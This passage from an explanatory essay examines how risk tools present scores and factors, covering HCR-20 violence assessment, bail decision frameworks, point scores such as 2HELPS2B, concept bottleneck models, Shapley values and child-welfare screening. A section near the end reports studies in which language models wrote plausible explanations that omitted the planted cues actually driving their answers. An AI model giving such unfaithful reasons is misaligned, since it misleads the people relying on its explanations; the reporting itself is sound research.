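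2. **Rate which factors are present.** The rating sheet by Douglas, Hart and colleagues (2013) has ten items about the past, such as violence, employment and substance use. Five more cover recent problems, such as symptoms and lack of insight, and five cover problems to expect in future, such as where he will live. The assessor marks each item as absent, partly or possibly present, or present, and can add factors that aren't on the list. This man has a history of violence, heavy drinking, mental illness and unemployment. His symptoms are now under control, but he plans to go back to the same building.
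3. **Judge how relevant each factor is to this person.** The assessor rates relevance as low, moderate or high. The mental illness and the drinking are highly relevant to this man's violence. He has rarely held a job, but he has been violent only when ill, so the assessor rates employment low.
4. **Explain how the factors could lead to violence.** Assessors call this explanation a formulation. Here it might be that drinking leads him to skip his medication, that without it he becomes suspicious of people nearby, and that living beside the same neighbour gives him a target.
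5. **Describe what he might do.** He could attack the neighbour again, or he could move in with his sister and come to suspect her instead.
6. **Plan how to prevent it.** The plan might include injections in place of tablets, treatment for drinking, a flat elsewhere, and a list of warning signs for the sister.
7. **Give overall ratings.** The assessor rates the man low, moderate or high on three scales, and sets a date for reassessment. The scales cover future violence (and so how much attention the case needs), serious physical harm, and imminent violence.

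The three scales separate aspects of risk that a single probability can combine. A patient who often shoves people poses a very different risk from one who might one day stab someone, even if the first is much more likely to be violent this year.

According to Challinor and colleagues, the designers of the previous version saw little point in adding up a patient's risk factors and comparing the total with a cut-off, and the current manual also tells assessors not to combine their ratings by formula. A second man could have the same marks at step 2 but have only ever been violent when robbing people for drug money. His total would be identical, but the injections and the new flat wouldn't help him. As with the two stroke patients who both score 2, the total doesn't show the difference that matters for treatment. A better-weighted total wouldn't solve the problem this time, because the same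 factor plays a different part in each man's violence.

History also does little to distinguish patients in the places where clinicians use the HCR-20 most. Minoudis, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a modified procedure for rating the presence of HCR-20 V3*, studied 225 men in British prisons and secure hospitals. When the researchers turned the ratings into points, the men averaged 16.7 out of 20 for their histories and 1.95 out of 2 for past violence. They averaged 5.8 out of 10 for recent problems, and those scores varied much more relative to the length of the scale. Staff already know that nearly all these men have a violent past, so a list of current problems is more useful to them.

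The method has an obvious weakness between the third step and the fourth, where the assessor has to turn a page of ratings into an explanation. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* notes that critics object to how informally assessors do this. Dawes would have objected too, because the assessor still has to combine the facts in their head, and formulas usually do that better than people.

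### What clinicians prefer

Clinicians dislike giving probabilities. *Risk communication* (Heilbrun, Philipson and colleagues, 1999) reports two surveys. In the first, only one of 55 psychiatrists and psychologists said he used numerical probabilities to describe a risk of violence. Together the respondents gave nine reasons for avoiding numbers, and a second group of 59 clinicians then rated how important those reasons were.

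Later surveys compared the formats more systematically. Heilbrun, O'Neill and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing normative approaches to communicating violence risk*, wrote to 1,000 practising American psychologists and got answers from 256. Each psychologist read eight short case descriptions, which varied in three ways:

- the task was to predict violence or to manage it;
- the person's risk was high or low;
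- the risk factors were fixed, like past convictions, or could change.

Three features with two options each made eight cases. Every psychologist saw all eight, in varying order, so the researchers could compare how the same psychologist rated a format in different circumstances. For each case, the psychologists rated the value of six ways of reporting the risk. They gave the highest ratings to a report that identified the factors applying to the person and specified interventions to reduce the risk. Specialists in violence risk had rated this same kind of report highest in Heilbrun, O'Neill and colleagues (2000), *Expert Approaches to Communicating Violence Risk*, which also used eight cases and six formats.

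So the preference seems real, though nearly three quarters of the psychologists sent the national survey didn't reply. But it doesn't show that the preferred reports lead to better decisions. The respondents write risk reports, while judges and hospital boards act on them, and people who treat patients for a living might be expected to favour a report that leads to treatment. The Ann Arbor hospital's rejection of a more accurate formula shows that clinicians' preferences are a poor guide to accuracy. To find out whether a format improves decisions, researchers have to give different reports to the people deciding, as they did in an experiment that showed jurors reports containing only interventions.

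### Does the judgement cost accuracy?

Most of the evidence suggests that structured professional judgement predicts no worse than a formula, although it should do worse if people combine facts as badly as Dawes thought. Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment* summarises the main reviews, though the university sells training in the HCR-20 and so has an interest in the answer.

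| Review | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Guy (2008) | 113 studies of structured judgement | about as accurate as statistical instruments, especially when researchers tested assessors' overall ratings |
| Singh and colleagues (2011) | 68 studies, 25,980 people, nine instruments | the two approaches predicted violence about equally well |
| Fazel and colleagues (2012) | 73 samples, 24,827 people | the type of instrument made no significant difference |
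| Viljoen and colleagues (2025) | direct comparisons of tools with unaided judgement | tools of both types added to accuracy |

*Do structured risk assessments predict violent, any, and sexual offending better than unstructured judgement?* (Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues, 2021) examined the earlier reviews that called tools superior and found that none had compared them directly with unaided judgement. About two thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or before, and 89% had serious flaws. Many used legal or administrative decisions as a stand-in for clinicians' predictions. The preregistered 2025 analysis did make the direct comparison, and the tools still predicted better. The evidence for using a structured tool is therefore much stronger than the evidence for choosing either kind of tool over the other.

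Predictions can be equally accurate and still often wrong. Across the instruments for violent offending that Fazel and colleagues reviewed, 41% of the people classed as high risk went on to offend violently, while 91% of those classed as low risk did not. If a court detained everyone in the high-risk group, most of them would not have been violent. A 2013 review by Singh and colleagues also found that studies co-written by an instrument's designer reported about twice the predictive accuracy of independent studies.

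A bigger problem with counting this research as support for human judgement is that much of it tested scores instead. Challinor and colleagues looked at 206 papers that used the HCR-20, whose designers advise against testing it this way. Of the 191 that used the second version, 176 relied on scores, usually made by adding up the items. Half of the 191 tested how well the instrument predicted an outcome. All of these used a score, and only a quarter of them also tested the assessor's overall rating. Chevalier (2017) makes the same complaint about structured judgement instruments generally, and adds that researchers who do test the overall rating rarely compare it with the total score.

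A total of twenty items scored 0, 1 or 2 is very close to Dawes's formula with equal weights. When such a total predicts violence well, that is evidence that the list contains good factors, and if anything it supports Dawes. The evidence for the judgement itself comes from the smaller group of studies that tested overall ratings, which is why Guy's finding about them matters so much. One possible explanation is that assessors who have just marked twenty items are influenced by how many they marked, so their overall ratings roughly follow the total. If so, the structure makes assessors more consistent, and their freedom to depart from the total neither helps nor hurts much on average.

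Supporters can reply that prediction was never the HCR-20's aim. They would judge it by whether patients become less violent, so equal accuracy is enough if the method also produces better treatment plans. But only one of the 206 papers measured whether using the HCR-20 reduced violence. Belfrage and colleagues (2004) introduced it on a wing of a maximum-security prison with 47 residents, and violent incidents fell from 14 a year to 5. The study had no comparison group, so the fall could partly reflect an unusually bad year beforehand. The staff also received training and drew up new management plans as a team, and either might have helped without the HCR-20's twenty items.

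None of the 21 papers on the current version examined the fifth or sixth step, where the assessor imagines what could happen and plans how to prevent it. One examined the quality of formulations and, according to Palo Alto University's *Do Risk Formulations Differ Depending on which Version of the HCR-20 is used*, found them better under the current version than the previous one, but still in need of improvement. So researchers have mostly studied the part of the HCR-20 that resembles a score and neglected the parts meant to improve on a score.

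### A factor can predict harm without causing it

Even a perfect list of factors that predict violence could lead to a useless plan, because changing those factors may not make anyone less violent.

Suppose a hospital follows 200 men after discharge. Half drink heavily, and 40% of these become violent, compared with 10% of the others. Heavy drinkers are also much more likely to be out of work, but having a job makes no difference to whether a man becomes violent.

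| | Unemployed | Employed |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy drinkers | 32 of 80 become violent | 8 of 20 |
| Other men | 2 of 20 | 8 of 80 |
| All men | 34 of 100 | 16 of 100 |

Unemployed men are more than twice as likely to become violent as employed men, so a model that doesn't record drinking will correctly treat unemployment as a strong predictor. A clinician who sees "unemployed" may well arrange a job. But if the hospital found work for all 100 unemployed men, 50 of the 200 men would still become violent. Helping the drinkers to stop might prevent up to 30 of those cases, if drinking causes the difference in violence between drinkers and non-drinkers.

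A score may also rest on unemployment, so it has the same flaw. But the flaw does more harm in a list of factors, because people are much more likely to read a list as things to fix. The main argument for the list was that it helps people decide what to change.

Minoudis and colleagues cite three studies in which the likelihood of later violence rose and fell with ratings of recent and future problems. This is better evidence than a single comparison between patients, because fixed differences between people can't explain it, but it doesn't establish which problem to treat. If a man stops drinking and finds a job soon afterwards, his employment rating may improve as his violence falls, even though the job didn't cause the fall.

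### Marking the factors that someone can change

The simplest approach is to mark the changeable factors on the screen and list age and past convictions separately for anyone who wants to judge the overall risk. The HCR-20 already does something similar by separating a person's history from recent and future problems. But a factor that can change isn't necessarily a useful target. The designer needs evidence, ideally from trials, that treating it reduces violence. In 2001, Dvoskin and Heilbrun wrote that prediction had advanced a great deal over the previous decade, but that the field had made almost no scientific progress on reducing risk.

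The relevance ratings are meant to solve the problem one patient at a time. Minoudis and colleagues define relevance as "putative causal relevance", meaning the factor's supposed role in causing this person's violence or in making the risk harder to manage. Clinicians sometimes have good grounds for this judgement. If a man has come off his medication five times and attacked someone each time, and has never been violent while taking it, his history is fairly strong evidence about what to do. More often the clinician has one or two incidents and a plausible explanation. A mistaken explanation is hard to detect because nobody can see what would have happened without the drinking or the delusion, whereas a badly calibrated probability can be detected once enough outcomes are known.

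### Estimating the risk under each action

Another reply is to keep the numbers but use more than one. The *Triage Score* framework of Imai and colleagues starts from the risk under each available decision, instead of only the risk if nobody intervenes. For bail, let p₀ be the chance that a defendant is rearrested if released without cash bail, and p₁ the chance if the judge imposes it. Count a rearrest as a cost of 1, and let c be the cost of imposing bail, to the defendant and to everyone else. In the simplest case:

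- Release without bail has an expected cost of p₀.
- Imposing bail has an expected cost of c + p₁.

Bail is then the better choice only if it lowers the risk by more than it costs:

**impose bail when p₀ − p₁ > c**

An ordinary risk score supplies only p₀, the probability of rearrest if bail is not imposed. Imai and colleagues show that relying on it amounts to treating a rearrest after bail as harmless, so the rule becomes "impose bail when p₀ > c". If c is 0.10, meaning that imposing bail is a tenth as bad as a rearrest, a judge following this rule would impose bail whenever p₀ is above 10%.

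| | Risk without bail | Risk with bail | Using the first risk only | Using both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First defendant | 40% | 38% | bail | no bail |
| Second defendant | 25% | 10% | bail | bail |

The first defendant is the more likely to be rearrested, but bail would hardly change that.

The difference p₀ − p₁ can also be explained using the four kinds of defendant described earlier, which Imai and colleagues call "safe", "preventable", "backlash" and "hopeless". Preventable and hopeless defendants are rearrested if released without bail, while backlash and hopeless defendants are rearrested if the judge imposes bail. Subtracting one risk from the other cancels out the hopeless cases, leaving the share of people whom bail keeps from rearrest minus the share whom it causes to be rearrested. The court doesn't need to know which kind a particular defendant is, and it couldn't find out,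 because nobody can observe the same person both with and without bail.

A court may also care about what would have happened under a different decision. Imposing bail on someone who would have stayed out of trouble anyway looks worse than imposing it on someone whom bail kept from committing a crime, although neither is rearrested. The framework lets a court count the unnecessary bail as an extra loss, which Imai and colleagues call regret. To make the calculation possible, they assume that the value of the actual outcome and the value of the alternative add together.

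They applied the method to an experiment in four Utah counties, where judges saw the PSA for a randomly chosen set of defendants. Judges imposed cash bail contrary to the PSA's recommendation in 46.1% of cases when they saw the score and 52.7% when they didn't. Whether the more lenient decisions were better depended on the values chosen. The more harmful bail was assumed to be, the wider the range of other assumptions under which judges did better with the score. For some combinations of values, the data couldn't show which was better.

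The Utah data also show why the second risk is hard to estimate. Among defendants whose judges didn't see the PSA but whom it would have recommended for release, 14.0% of those given cash bail were rearrested within two years, against 9.8% of those released without it. Bail might have increased rearrests, or judges might have imposed it on people who were riskier in ways the score missed. To separate the two explanations, the researchers have to compare similar defendants who got different decisions, which requires knowing everything relevant that the judge knew. It is plausible that they did in Utah, because the judges worked from paper files without a hearing and the researchers obtained those files, including the arresting officers' sworn statements. That assumption would be much harder to defend in a court where the judge watches the defendant for ten minutes.

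Imai and colleagues built a framework for evaluating decisions, not a score ready for judges to use. But it weakens the case for showing factors, because a court choosing between two actions could get what it needs from two probabilities, without seeing the factors. This objection is weaker when there are more options. With only four bail decisions and two outcomes, an unrestricted version of the framework already needs 64 separate values. A clinician planning a discharge chooses among drugs, doses, flats, degrees of supervision and treatments for drinking, in combinations that few hospitals have tried often enough to estimate a risk for each. For the man who attacked his neighbour, someone still has to start from the factors and work out which to change.

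## The case for showing a score together with its factors

If people weigh facts badly but need those facts to choose a response, the obvious answer is to show the score and its factors together. The model weighs the facts, and the person deciding can check them.

How well this works depends on how the factors are connected to the score. Suppose a screen shows a 50% risk of a seizure and lists "earlier seizures" as a factor, but the doctor knows the patient has never had one. The doctor needs to know the risk without that factor. Some models let the doctor work it out by hand, and some recalculate when the doctor types in a correction. Others show a number beside each factor that can be mistaken for how much the risk would change without it.

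### Scores that are the sum of their factors

Point scores such as CHADS2 are the most closely connected to their factors, because the model does little more than add up the points for each factor. Choosing the points is the hard part. Designers with enough data often fit a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, and round its decimal weights to whole numbers.

Rounding the weights to whole numbers can ruin a good model. Liu and colleagues give the example of six weights: 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15. These round to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so three factors drop out and the other three count equally. When Ustun and Rudin tried rounding on data from 41,188 telemarketing calls, it removed every factor and left a model that gave every customer an 11.9% chance of opening an account. The actual rate was 11.3%, so the model was very well calibrated but useless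 for telling customers apart.

Ustun and Rudin's own method, RiskSLIM, searches for whole-number points directly. A case's points and a constant add up to a total, s, and the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns the total into a probability. The method looks for the points that give the lowest value of:

**average of log(1 + e^(−y × s)) + C × number of factors**

Here y is 1 for past cases that had the outcome and −1 for those that didn't. The first part is large when the model gave a low probability to something that happened, or a high one to something that didn't. The second part adds a small penalty, C, for each factor. Designers can add rules, such as that the score may use at most five factors, or that an earlier seizure may never lower the risk. The search discards groups of candidate scores that can't beat the best one found so far. If it finishes, it proves that no better score exists for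 those data under those rules, so a designer who gets a poor result knows to relax the rules.

One score built this way, 2HELPS2B, predicts whether an intensive-care patient will have a seizure in the next 24 hours. It gives 2 points for brief rhythmic discharges, a pattern in the patient's brain-wave recording. It gives 1 point for earlier seizures and 1 for each of four other features of the recording.

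| Total points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of a seizure | under 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | over 95% |

A patient with brief rhythmic discharges and earlier seizures has 3 points and a 50% risk. If the earlier seizures turn out to come from another patient's record, the total falls to 2 and the risk to 27%. The doctor can make that correction in a few seconds without a computer and get the same answer as the model.

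### What simplicity costs

The doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital who worked with Ustun and Rudin then asked for an even simpler model, with at most four factors and several other restrictions. The data came from 5,427 recordings at 41 hospitals. In the table below, AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who will have a seizure than to a random patient who won't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed risk.

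| Model | Factors | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression without restrictions | 29 | 0.844 | 2.6% |
| 2HELPS2B | 6 | 0.819 | 2.7% |
| RiskSLIM with five factors | 5 | 0.816 | 3.4% |
| RiskSLIM with four factors | 4 | 0.801 | 2.5% |
| Best rounded score under the same restrictions | 3 | 0.745 | 2.8% |

With 4 factors instead of 29, the model puts about 80 pairs of patients in 100 in the right order instead of 84. The loss is small, and the probabilities are as well calibrated as before. The doctors turned down the fifth factor because the slight gain didn't justify the time needed to check it. Most of the apparent loss of accuracy from simplifying the model in this case came from bad rounding. Someone who had tried only the rounded scores would have concluded that a usable score had to be much less accurate.

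These experiments also qualify Dawes's defence of equal weights. On data about 22,530 released prisoners, a score that gave every factor the same weight ranked them by risk of rearrest almost as well as RiskSLIM did, with an AUC of 0.698 against 0.699. But its calibration error was 21.8%, compared with 2.4% for RiskSLIM. Equal weights are therefore fine for filling a fixed number of places, which depends only on the ranking, but not for a court that wants to compare a probability with a threshold.

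RiskSLIM can be slow. FasterRisk, Liu and colleagues' method, takes minutes and usually finds slightly better scores. It first builds a good model with decimal weights by adding one factor at a time. It then swaps factors in and out to find other models that are almost as good. Finally, it multiplies the weights by various numbers before rounding them, so that a weight of 0.47 doesn't have to become 0, and adjusts the risk table to match.

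The swapping step reveals a weakness of all short lists of factors: several different lists may predict equally well. Liu and colleagues give two scores for whether a breast lesion is malignant, fitted to the same patients. One subtracts 2 points if the lesion is oval. The other doesn't include oval shape but adds a point if the patient is 45 or older. Their AUCs on new patients are 0.853 and 0.859. A 50-year-old with an oval, clearly outlined lesion gets a 6.0% risk from one and 9.7% from the other. The points show exactly how a model calculated its score, but a doctor who sees the second score shouldn't conclude that an oval shape is irrelevant, because other lists of factors can describe the same patient's risk about as well.

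### A larger model that still adds up

Twenty or thirty factors are too many for an index card, but a designer can group them. In *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) sorted 23 facts about each of roughly 10,000 applicants for credit secured on their homes into ten groups, such as late payments or the age of the person's accounts. A small model for each group estimates the risk of default from that group's facts alone. A second layer multiplies each of the ten estimates by a weight, adds them up and converts the total into one probability. The relevant weights can't be negative, so a longer credit history, for example, can never raise someone's predicted risk.

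The readable model had an AUC of 0.806, and XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees, had 0.800. The difference is too small to mean much, so in this case the readable model performed as well as the complicated one. A version without the ten groups had an AUC of 0.805, so the grouping serves only to help the reader. Both results come from a table of facts chosen by credit experts, and data like this leaves little room for a complicated model to do better.

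One of their example applicants has a 95.2% predicted risk. The two groups of factors that contribute most are late payments (1.973 points) and the age of the accounts (1.947 points). The system then lists the four most important factors within those groups. Two of the four are that the applicant's accounts are on average 48 months old or less, and that they are on average 69 months old or less. Anyone who meets the first condition also meets the second, so the list is accurate but one of its four places is wasted.

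### Predicting the factors first

An x-ray is a grid of pixels, and giving points to individual pixels makes no sense. For such cases, *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the older idea of having the model predict the factors first. Its main example grades the severity of knee arthritis. The first stage uses the x-ray to estimate ten features that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The second stage predicts the grade from those ten estimates alone.

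Training requires past x-rays for which radiologists have recorded both the grade and the ten concepts. Koh and colleagues compare three ways of using them. They can train the two stages separately, with the second stage learning from the radiologists' concept values. They can train the first stage and then train the second on its estimates. Or they can train both together to minimise, over all the x-rays:

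**error in the grade + λ × total error in the concepts**

The designer chooses λ. If λ is large, the model has to get the concepts right even when that makes the grade less accurate. If λ is close to zero, the model can use its ten "concepts" for whatever helps to predict the grade.

On the knee x-rays, basing the prediction on ten concepts alone did not make it less accurate. The typical error was 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary neural network. A second task was to identify 200 species of bird from photographs, using 112 features such as wing colour as the concepts. The concept model got 20% wrong when both stages were trained together and 24% when they were trained separately, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network. But the concept models did clearly better when the backgrounds changed. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background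 for training and then mixed up the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network got 63% wrong and the concept models about 48%, presumably because many species share a concept like wing colour, so the models saw it against many backgrounds in training.

Correcting a concept is simple. Suppose the second stage computes the grade as 0.5 + (1.0 × bone spur) + (1.5 × narrowing), and the first stage puts the spur at 0.9 and the narrowing at 0.2. The grade is 0.5 + 0.9 + 0.3, or 1.7. A radiologist notices that the "spur" is a flaw in the image and changes 0.9 to 0, and the grade drops to 0.8. (The real second stage was a small neural network, but the radiologist would do the same thing.)

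Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing the model's estimates with the values that radiologists had recorded. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. But when they set λ to 0.01, so that training put little weight on getting the concepts right, replacing the estimates with the recorded values made the predicted grades slightly less accurate.

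More recent models show the same mixture. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a model that labelled a photograph a barbershop because it had wrongly detected "a sign that says barbershop". Deleting that concept fixed the label. Supplying correct concepts raised accuracy from 81.7% to 87.1% on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and from 76.5% to 83.2% on the bird photographs. For the birds, it fixed 61% of the errors but also made about 10% of the previously correct answers wrong.

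### What a concept value can hide

Entering a true concept value can make a prediction worse because the model's own value sometimes contains information about more than that concept, a problem researchers call leakage. Suppose radiologists record only whether a bone spur is present, but the model outputs a decimal. During training, it could learn to output about 0.90 for younger patients with a spur and 0.95 for older ones. The second stage can then use the patient's age, although age isn't one of the concepts. A user will probably read the difference between 0.90 and 0.95 as a difference in confidence. If the user confirms the spur by typing 1, the information about age is lost and the predicted grade may become less accurate.

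Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives a formal definition. A concept leaks information about the answer if its predicted value tells you more about the answer than its true value does:

**I(predicted concept; answer) > I(true concept; answer)**

The symbol I stands for mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

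*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that accurate concepts can leak too, so a designer can't rule out leakage by checking that the concepts are correct. The paper's test gives a simple classifier only the concepts that have least to do with the answer. If the classifier does better with the model's values for those concepts than with the true values, the model's values must contain extra information about the answer.

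*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a harsher test. It shuffles the concept labels among the training images, so that a picture of a truck might get the concepts for a frog, and retrains the model. A model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should do no better than guessing. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage in its tests, but LF-CBM, which doesn't need people to label the concepts, leaked strongly.

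Low leakage isn't enough either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) scored four designs, with one training run each, and found that the design with almost no leakage predicted the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. Its leakage was low because it didn't use the concepts, so a user could correct them without changing the reasoning behind the prediction. Leakage measurements are also somewhat unsteady, since *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) found that their stability depends on the classifier used to make them.

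Espinosa Zarlenga thinks that some leakage is worth having, because designers can rarely list every concept that matters. If nobody labelled "scales", for example, a model that uses only the labelled concepts will struggle to recognise reptiles, but it can do much better if it gets the missing information another way. He therefore proposes letting models use extra information while training them to give the right answer after a user has corrected all the concepts. He argues that a leak-free model with an incomplete list can't fully explain its predictions either.

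This is a good argument for a model that people will judge by its accuracy, but it is weaker when a person has to use the factors to decide whether to believe the score. A doctor who sees ten concepts and a grade will assume that the grade came from those concepts. If it partly came from something else, the screen should at least show that, for example by giving the grade with and without the extra information. Koh and colleagues considered a separate channel for such information, and warned that it makes corrections less clean because the channel may also carry the concept the user has just changed.

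### Whether people gain from correcting concepts

Most of these results come from simulations in which the corrections are always right. Two recent studies tested the models with people. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani (2026) reports experiments with 705 participants and two yes-or-no classification tasks. People who could see and change the concepts sometimes did better than people working alone or with a model that showed no concepts, but only when they found the task difficult, could easily recognise the concepts, and used the controls.

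In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), correcting concepts brought people's answers closer to the model's but didn't make them significantly more accurate. Some lay participants also seemed to trust the model too much, perhaps because people find it harder to doubt an answer they helped produce.

Bogani's conditions make sense, because a correction helps only if the user can judge the concept better than the model can. A radiologist can see on an x-ray whether there is a spur. Many factors that matter in a violence assessment, such as a patient's lack of insight into his illness, are much harder to check. A clinician who overrides the model about insight may be replacing one doubtful judgement with another.

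### Dividing up a finished score

Institutions often have a model already and want factors to go with it. They can search inside the model for signs of the concepts they care about. When Koh and colleagues tried this on an ordinary network that grades knee x-rays, they recovered the concepts less accurately than a concept bottleneck model did, and they had no way to change one concept and see how the grade changed.

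The more common option is to divide the score among the model's inputs. Most tools do this with Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to share out the winnings of a team. Let v(S) be the model's average prediction when it has only the set of facts S. The contribution of fact i, out of n facts in all, is:

**φᵢ = sum over all sets S without i of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]**

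The contribution of fact i is the average change in the prediction when that fact is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the facts one at a time.

Suppose a model predicts whether a child will be taken into care, and the child is an infant with earlier referrals to social services.

| Facts given to the model | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Infant | 16% |
| Earlier referrals | 14% |
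| Both | 30% |

With two facts there are only two orders, so each counts for half:

- "Infant" adds 6 points if it comes first (16 − 10) and 16 if it comes second (30 − 14), so its contribution is 11.
- "Earlier referrals" adds 4 points if it comes first (14 − 10) and 14 if it comes second (30 − 16), so its contribution is 9.

The contributions add up to 20, exactly the gap between this child's 30% and the average of 10%. The method's great attraction is that it accounts for the whole score, and the bars on the screen look just like points.

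But subtracting a factor's contribution doesn't necessarily give the model's prediction without that factor. Suppose the social worker finds out that the earlier referrals were about another family with the same name. The screen shows 30%, with 9 points for referrals, so the social worker would naturally correct the prediction to 21%. The model's prediction without the referrals is actually 16%, and it could be lower still if the child's true record is clean. Together, the two facts add 10 points more than the sum of their separate effects, and the Shapley formula splits those 10 points evenly between them. Subtracting the contribution for referrals therefore removes only 5 of the 10 points. Letting the user delete the entry and rerun the model would solve this problem.

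The designer also has to decide how to handle a fact withheld from the model. The software usually fills the gap with values from other cases, and the contributions depend on which cases it uses. Infants have had less time to collect referrals than teenagers, so filling in an infant's referral history from all children will give different contributions than filling it in from other infants only. Twenty facts can form over a million different sets, so SHAP, the most widely used software for calculating contributions, relies on shortcuts.

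Explanations added afterwards can also confuse the person they describe. Chen and colleagues give the example of a credit report that lists using little of the available credit as a point in someone's favor and having too few accounts as a point against them. Both comments might describe the model accurately, but the reader can't tell whether to borrow more or less.

### Child-welfare screeners in Colorado

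Screeners who take calls about possible child abuse decide which families to investigate. For *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked with 19 screeners in a Colorado county that was introducing a risk score from 1 to 20. The score was based on a model's estimate of how likely a child was to be removed from home within two years. The screeners spent five to ten minutes on each case and already used much of that time to list the facts that made abuse more or less likely.

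When the screeners tried the score by itself on past referrals, they tended to ignore it if they disagreed with it. In an interview afterwards, one team said they "wish we knew how we got to the score". Zytek and colleagues then designed several displays to accompany the score. One showed the SHAP contribution of each factor, and another let users change the facts and see how the score changed. Others showed which factors mattered most to the model overall and past cases with the same score.

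Thirteen screeners tested the displays across 73 case reviews. They marked the list of contributions as helpful in 92% of the reviews, the past cases with the same score in 21%, and the tool for changing facts in 16%. They never marked the model's overall priorities as helpful. The screeners wanted to know about the child in each case and had little interest in how the model worked.

This creates a problem, because contributions describe the model. One screener saw that missing dates of birth for two parents had lowered a child's score, "which I can't imagine is protective". The bar may have been accurate, since families with incomplete records might have lost their children less often in the county's data for reasons unrelated to safety. But a screener thinking about the family will read the bar as the strange claim that missing dates of birth make a child safer.

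Some of the confusion was easier to fix. The model used a child's age both as a number and as a set of age bands, so one band could have a large bar while age itself had almost none. Zytek and colleagues summed the related contributions into a single bar and cut the default list from over 400 factors to 10. They also replaced entries like "child has siblings: false" with plain statements. Many researchers would call the underlying model, a linear regression, easy to interpret, but that helped screeners little when its inputs made no sense to them.

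The study shows that screeners liked the contributions, but it could not show whether the contributions improved their decisions. The referral descriptions were real but the factor values were synthetic, so there were no true outcomes to compare with the decisions. The reason screeners gave most often for trusting the model was that its score agreed with what they already thought. If factors mainly reassure people who already agree with the model, they will do little to correct people who are wrong.

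### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can explain its answer in sentences instead of bars. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, reads an operator's written policy and the content to be judged, then returns a label and its reasoning about how the policy applies. If a games forum bans the sale of cheating software, the explanation might point to the sentence in a post that offers some for sale. A moderator can check that the sentence is there and that the policy covers it, which would be harder with a score of 0.87 or a row of bars.

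That check establishes whether the stated reason supports the label, but not whether it produced the label. The model might have based the label on the writer's dialect and then cited a rule that fitted. This can't happen with a point score, because its factors are the calculation. A language model generates its explanation as it does any other text, and nothing in the design forces the explanation to match the process behind the answer.

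Researchers have tested whether a model's explanation matches what drove its answer by planting a cue and checking whether the explanation mentions it. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then picked (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible explanations that almost never mentioned the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic added hints to questions for newer models that reason at length before answering, and looked at cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, and a current one could do better or worse, but an institution can't assume that the reasons its model gives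 are the real ones just because they are good reasons.

The institution can run the same kind of test on its own cases. If an explanation relies on a particular sentence in the post or a rule in the policy, the institution can remove it and see whether the label changes. It can also change something that shouldn't matter, such as the writer's name or dialect, and see whether the label changes even though the explanation doesn't mention the change. These tests need many cases, since a post may break two rules and keep its label after one of them is deleted. The institution has to run them beforehand, because a moderator with one post and one well-written explanation can't tell whether the explanation gives the real reason for the label.

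## Whether a score is enough for someone who knows what the model does not

If a model is as good as the data allow, a user who knows nothing beyond its inputs needs only the score to judge the risk. But doctors, judges and social workers usually know something more. Whether they need to see the factors depends on how that extra information relates to the model's inputs.

### When the odds can simply be multiplied

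A score is still enough if the private information is independent of the model's inputs given the outcome. Suppose a doctor notices that a patient looks tired. Independence means that among patients who have the disease, the model's inputs don't help predict who looks tired, and the same is true among patients who don't have it.

The doctor can then update the score using odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it isn't. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, give the rule. If x is the score and s is the private information:

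**odds after learning s = x / (1 − x) × P(s if the outcome is present) / P(s if it is absent)**

The model's inputs affect the answer only through the score. If two patients have the same score and both look tired, they have the same risk, whichever factors produced the score.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a disease that affects 0.1% of people. A model and a doctor each flag 70% of the patients who have the disease and 1% of those who don't, so a flag is 70 times as common among the sick. One flag raises the odds of disease from 1:999 to 70:999, a probability of 6.5%. If both flag the same patient, and their flags are independent given the disease, the odds rise to 4,900:999, or 83.1%. To get this right, the doctor has to know how reliable each flag is, but not why the model raised its flag.

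But the doctor also has to know that the two flags are independent, and can't tell that from the number. At a minimum, the doctor needs to know what kind of information the model uses.

### Two cases with a score of 31%

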